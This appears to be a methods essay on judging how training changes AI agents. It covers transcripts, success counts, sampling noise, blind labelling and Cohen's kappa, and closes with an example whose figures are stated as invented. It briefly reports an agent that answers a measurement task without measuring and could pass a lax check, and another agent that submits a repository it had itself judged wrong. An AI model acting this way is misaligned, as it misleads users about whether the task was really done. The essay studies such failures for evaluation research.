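The apple pie task from Shen and colleagues shows how the agent's behavior changed with training. The early checkpoint kept returning to its first recipe and wrote "I remember seeing one with 613 ratings earlier". The trained agent gave up on one recipe because of a pop-up it could not close and on another because it gave no baking temperature, then found one that met every condition.

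Shen and colleagues also counted actions on 78 validation tasks. Going back a page and opening Bing became more common at 30 turns, and success rose too. In a run limited to 10 turns, these actions kept declining. This comparison provides much stronger evidence than the recipe alone would. However, the count combines the two actions, and the paper lists frequent returns to Bing as one of the agent's faults. The increase could come from better exploration, giving up on websites too easily, or both.

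Xi and colleagues argue that longer budgets encourage planning, reflection and strategic backtracking. Their transcripts compare an untrained model with a trained agent, so they do not show when a behaviour appeared. In one BabyAI task, both must reach a blue box. The untrained model goes through four doors, wanders back and forth and never finds it. The trained agent takes the same route at first, but turns back before the fourth door and finds the box behind a different door.

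The success rates provide little evidence that the curriculum caused this. On BabyAI's "go to" tasks, which appear to include this one, the untrained model succeeded 71% of the time, and the agents trained with and without a growing budget both succeeded every time.

KLong, the agent that Liu and colleagues trained to reproduce research papers, scored 55.9 before reinforcement learning, then 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 after reinforcement learning stages with time limits of two, four and six hours. A case study describes one trajectory, in which the agent reads the paper, analyses it, writes code, runs experiments and refines the code. This trajectory shows that the agent can work in a sensible order, but without a matching one from an earlier checkpoint, it does not help explain the 3.9-point gain in the last stage.

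Training curves are harder to interpret, because the tasks or the limits on the agent can change from stage to stage. When Xi and colleagues train an agent on search questions, its reward rises as the turn limit grows, which they attribute partly to new patterns of reasoning and interaction. But a higher limit could also raise the reward of an unchanged agent, by letting it finish attempts that the old limit would have cut off.

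The timing of a rise can help distinguish these explanations. One update barely changes the weights, so a sudden jump at the start of a stage probably comes from the new limit or tasks. A gradual climb while both stay fixed is better evidence of learning. Similarly, a drop when the tasks get harder does not mean the agent has become worse.

### What transcripts can reveal

Transcripts can show when an agent reaches the right answer without doing the task as intended. In one of Xi and colleagues' ScienceWorld examples, a trained agent had to measure the melting point of water and choose the red box if it was above −10 °C. The simulator rejected its commands to examine the water. The agent then wrote that water melts at 0 °C and chose the correct box, the red one, without measuring anything. The simulator scored the attempt 0, but a check of only the chosen box would have counted it as a success.

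Transcripts can also show why an agent fails. Shen and colleagues' agent had to find a software repository created in 2022. It found one from 2021, wrote that the repository did not meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. More practice at searching would not fix this error, since the agent had already noticed the problem.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 12 software bugs that looked easy because each fix changed at most ten lines in a single file. None of 19 agents fixed any of them. In the transcripts, the best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten. It mostly lacked an understanding of how parts of the software worked together, and the size of a fix doesn't show whether that understanding is needed.

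Reading transcripts can also suggest what to count. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), researchers read 900 transcripts without preset categories. When they noticed a pattern, such as a model confusing two similar column names, they looked for it in later transcripts and went back to check the earlier ones.

### The problem with selected examples

A single transcript shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Suppose an agent backtracks successfully in 1% of attempts, both before and after a stage. A sample of 1,000 attempts from each checkpoint would then contain about ten successes. Printing a success from after the stage beside an ordinary failure from before it would wrongly suggest that the stage improved backtracking.

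Something similar may have happened with the "Aha!" moments that earlier work reported in reasoning models, where a model seems to realise its mistake partway through a solution. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million solutions from hundreds of checkpoints and found that such changes of strategy were rare, did not become more frequent with training, and seldom improved accuracy. These models were not trained as agents, but claims that agents "learned to reflect" need the same kind of check.

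### A terminal agent that learned to persist

In October 2026, Dang, Just and Jia combined transcripts with counts in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They fine-tuned four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 59,407 trajectories from a stronger model, but used a different cutoff for each copy: about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens per trajectory. The shorter cutoffs remove much of what the stronger model did after something went wrong. The four copies are separate models, not stages of one curriculum.

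Each model made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The models' total successes, from the shortest cutoff to the longest, were 78, 97, 111 and 110. Dang and colleagues conclude that models trained on short trajectories give up too early, while those trained on the longest ones persist too long. The table gives successes out of eight on three tasks, with the average number of turns per attempt in brackets.

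| Task | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernise a Fortran build | 2 (10.5) | 3 (15.5) | 3 (11.6) | 7 (12.9) |
| Web scraping | 2 (6.9) | 8 (7.4) | 3 (7.3) | 5 (9.3) |
| Text editor | 4 (28.3) | 5 (13.0) | 1 (18.8) | 3 (23.1) |

The Fortran task is the clearest example of recovery because the agent can succeed only by repairing a failed build. The 16K model also used fewer turns than the 8K model, so it did not succeed just by taking more turns.

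The transcripts help explain the web-scraper results. After seeing the main bug, the 4K model dismissed it, edited the wrong file or got stuck on an unrelated error. The 16K model recovered from errors in four of its five successful attempts. In its failed attempts, it often broke a working script over a small formatting problem. The text-editor results are consistent with this explanation, with fewer successes and longer attempts at 16K than at 8K, but the descriptions of broken scripts come only from the web scraper.

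Some results do not fit Dang and colleagues' account of persistence. They describe the 12K model as productively persistent, but it did worse than the 16K model on both the scraper and the text editor. On the scraper, it took no more turns than the 8K model, so excessive persistence probably doesn't explain its drop from eight successes to three. On the text editor, the 4K model took the most turns, although it supposedly gives up early.

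They also tested a short-then-long curriculum. Training the 8K model further on the longer trajectories at 16K gave 123 successes, compared with 110 for training at 16K from the start. Repeated evaluations varied by less than three successes, so the gain is probably not evaluation noise. But the two-stage model also made two extra passes (epochs) through the longer trajectories.

### How little eight attempts can prove

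The 8K model succeeded in five of eight attempts on the text-editor task, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91%. The 16K model succeeded in three of eight, which gives a range of 9% to 76%. Two models that both have a true success rate of 50% will differ by at least two successes 45% of the time when each makes eight attempts. A developer would need about 60 attempts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 62.5% and 37.5%.

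Dang and colleagues acknowledge that differences of one or two successes in eight are within sampling noise. By that standard, the text-editor result alone is not evidence of harm. The Fortran gain, from three successes to seven, is stronger evidence, but if the success rate had not changed, there would still be about a 12% chance of a difference at least that extreme, according to Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts.

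Choosing examples after seeing the scores makes this worse. Together, the four models solved 34 tasks at least once. Between 12K and 16K, 11 of these tasks improved, by a total of 18 successes, and 13 got worse, by a total of 19. With so many tasks, a few large changes are likely by chance, and a researcher is most likely to investigate those. Running 60 new attempts on the chosen tasks would take fairly little compute and would check whether the changes hold up.

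### Turning an observation into a measurement

The researcher should define the behaviour before reading the transcripts used to measure it. The two ways Dang and colleagues counted recovery show why the definition matters. In their automatic count, they labelled a success "reactive" if any real command error appeared in the terminal, and "proactive" otherwise. In their manual count, which covered 36 tasks, they labelled a success reactive only if the relevant problem occurred and the agent then repaired it.

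For the 4K model, the automatic count found 61 reactive successes and 17 proactive ones, while the manual count found 27 and 42. Harmless errors, such as looking for a file that does not exist, may explain much of the difference. Between 4K and 16K, the reactive share of successes fell from 78% to 75% in the automatic count but rose from 39% to 44% in the manual one. Neither count gives a recovery rate, because both leave out failed attempts, and a recovery rate needs to include every attempt in which the agent had something to recover from.

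Next, the researcher should sample transcripts at random from every checkpoint, using the same tasks and interaction budget. If a program can detect the behaviour, it can check every transcript. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) does this for failed tool requests by an agent that writes weather reports. The version that practised component skills before writing reports had a lower failure rate at every checkpoint tested than the version trained only on reports. At step 163, its rate was 2.4%, compared with 21.5%, for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.3%, compared with 0.9%, for a 27-billion-parameter one. It also had extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

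If people judge the behaviour, they should not know which checkpoint produced each transcript. The researcher can shuffle the transcripts together and remove checkpoint names and turn limits. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, the researchers read the transcripts one model at a time, so what they saw in one model's transcripts could have influenced what they noticed in the next.

At least two raters should label the same transcripts independently. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond what chance would produce:

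κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), a language model drafted labels for programming transcripts, and two people reviewed and corrected them. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, though starting from a model's draft may have made them agree more often.

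Using a language model as the only rater is riskier. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a model found planning in 22 of 56 steps and a person found it in 11. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.22), though the test covered only eight trajectories. Three models given the same written definitions did better in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), but on one set of transcripts their agreement fell from about 0.76 for broad categories to 0.65 for the finest ones. Broad, observable categories are therefore safer than labels such as "reflection".

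Finally, the researcher should test whether the behaviour predicts success on tasks of equal difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 attempts at 500 software-repair tasks. When they compared each agent's successes and failures across all tasks, longer attempts were associated with failure. When they compared attempts at the same task, longer attempts were associated with success. However, different agents made those attempts, and the stronger agents may have taken more steps. Comparing repeated attempts by one checkpoint at the same task would control for both task difficulty and agent strength.

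### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. After a training stage on three-service trips, a developer reads a few transcripts and notices the agent correcting bad bookings. The developer defines a conflict as a confirmation that contradicts the instruction or an earlier booking, and a recovery as changing or canceling the conflicting booking before making another. The developer picks 25 test tasks at random and runs the checkpoints from before and after the stage four times each on every task.

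| | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts with a conflict | 60 | 25 |
| Recoveries | 18 | 15 |
| Recovery rate | 30% | 60% |

The number of recoveries fell, but the recovery rate doubled because the agent caused fewer conflicts. The 30-point gain has a standard error of about 11 points, or somewhat more if attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes.

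Two raters, who do not know which checkpoint produced each attempt, label the 85 attempts with a conflict. They agree that 30 are recoveries and 45 are not. They disagree on the other ten, and each rater labels five of those as recoveries. Observed agreement (p_o) is therefore 0.88, agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.52, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.76. After discussion, the raters count three of the ten as recoveries, for a total of 33.

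The conflicts that remain after the stage may be easier to fix than those before it. To check this, the developer can replay the same trajectories up to a bad booking, then let the checkpoints from before and after the stage continue from there. This is similar to how Du and colleagues plotted success by the share of steps remaining.

Suppose the agent completes the trip in 70% of the attempts where it recovers from a conflict and 25% of the attempts where it hits a conflict but doesn't recover. The developer should then compare attempts by the same checkpoint at the same task. If the gap disappears, recovery may just be more common on easy trips. If the gap remains, recovery probably helps, but the developer still needs a control run, such as one that extends the previous stage, to find out whether the three-service tasks taught the agent to recover.
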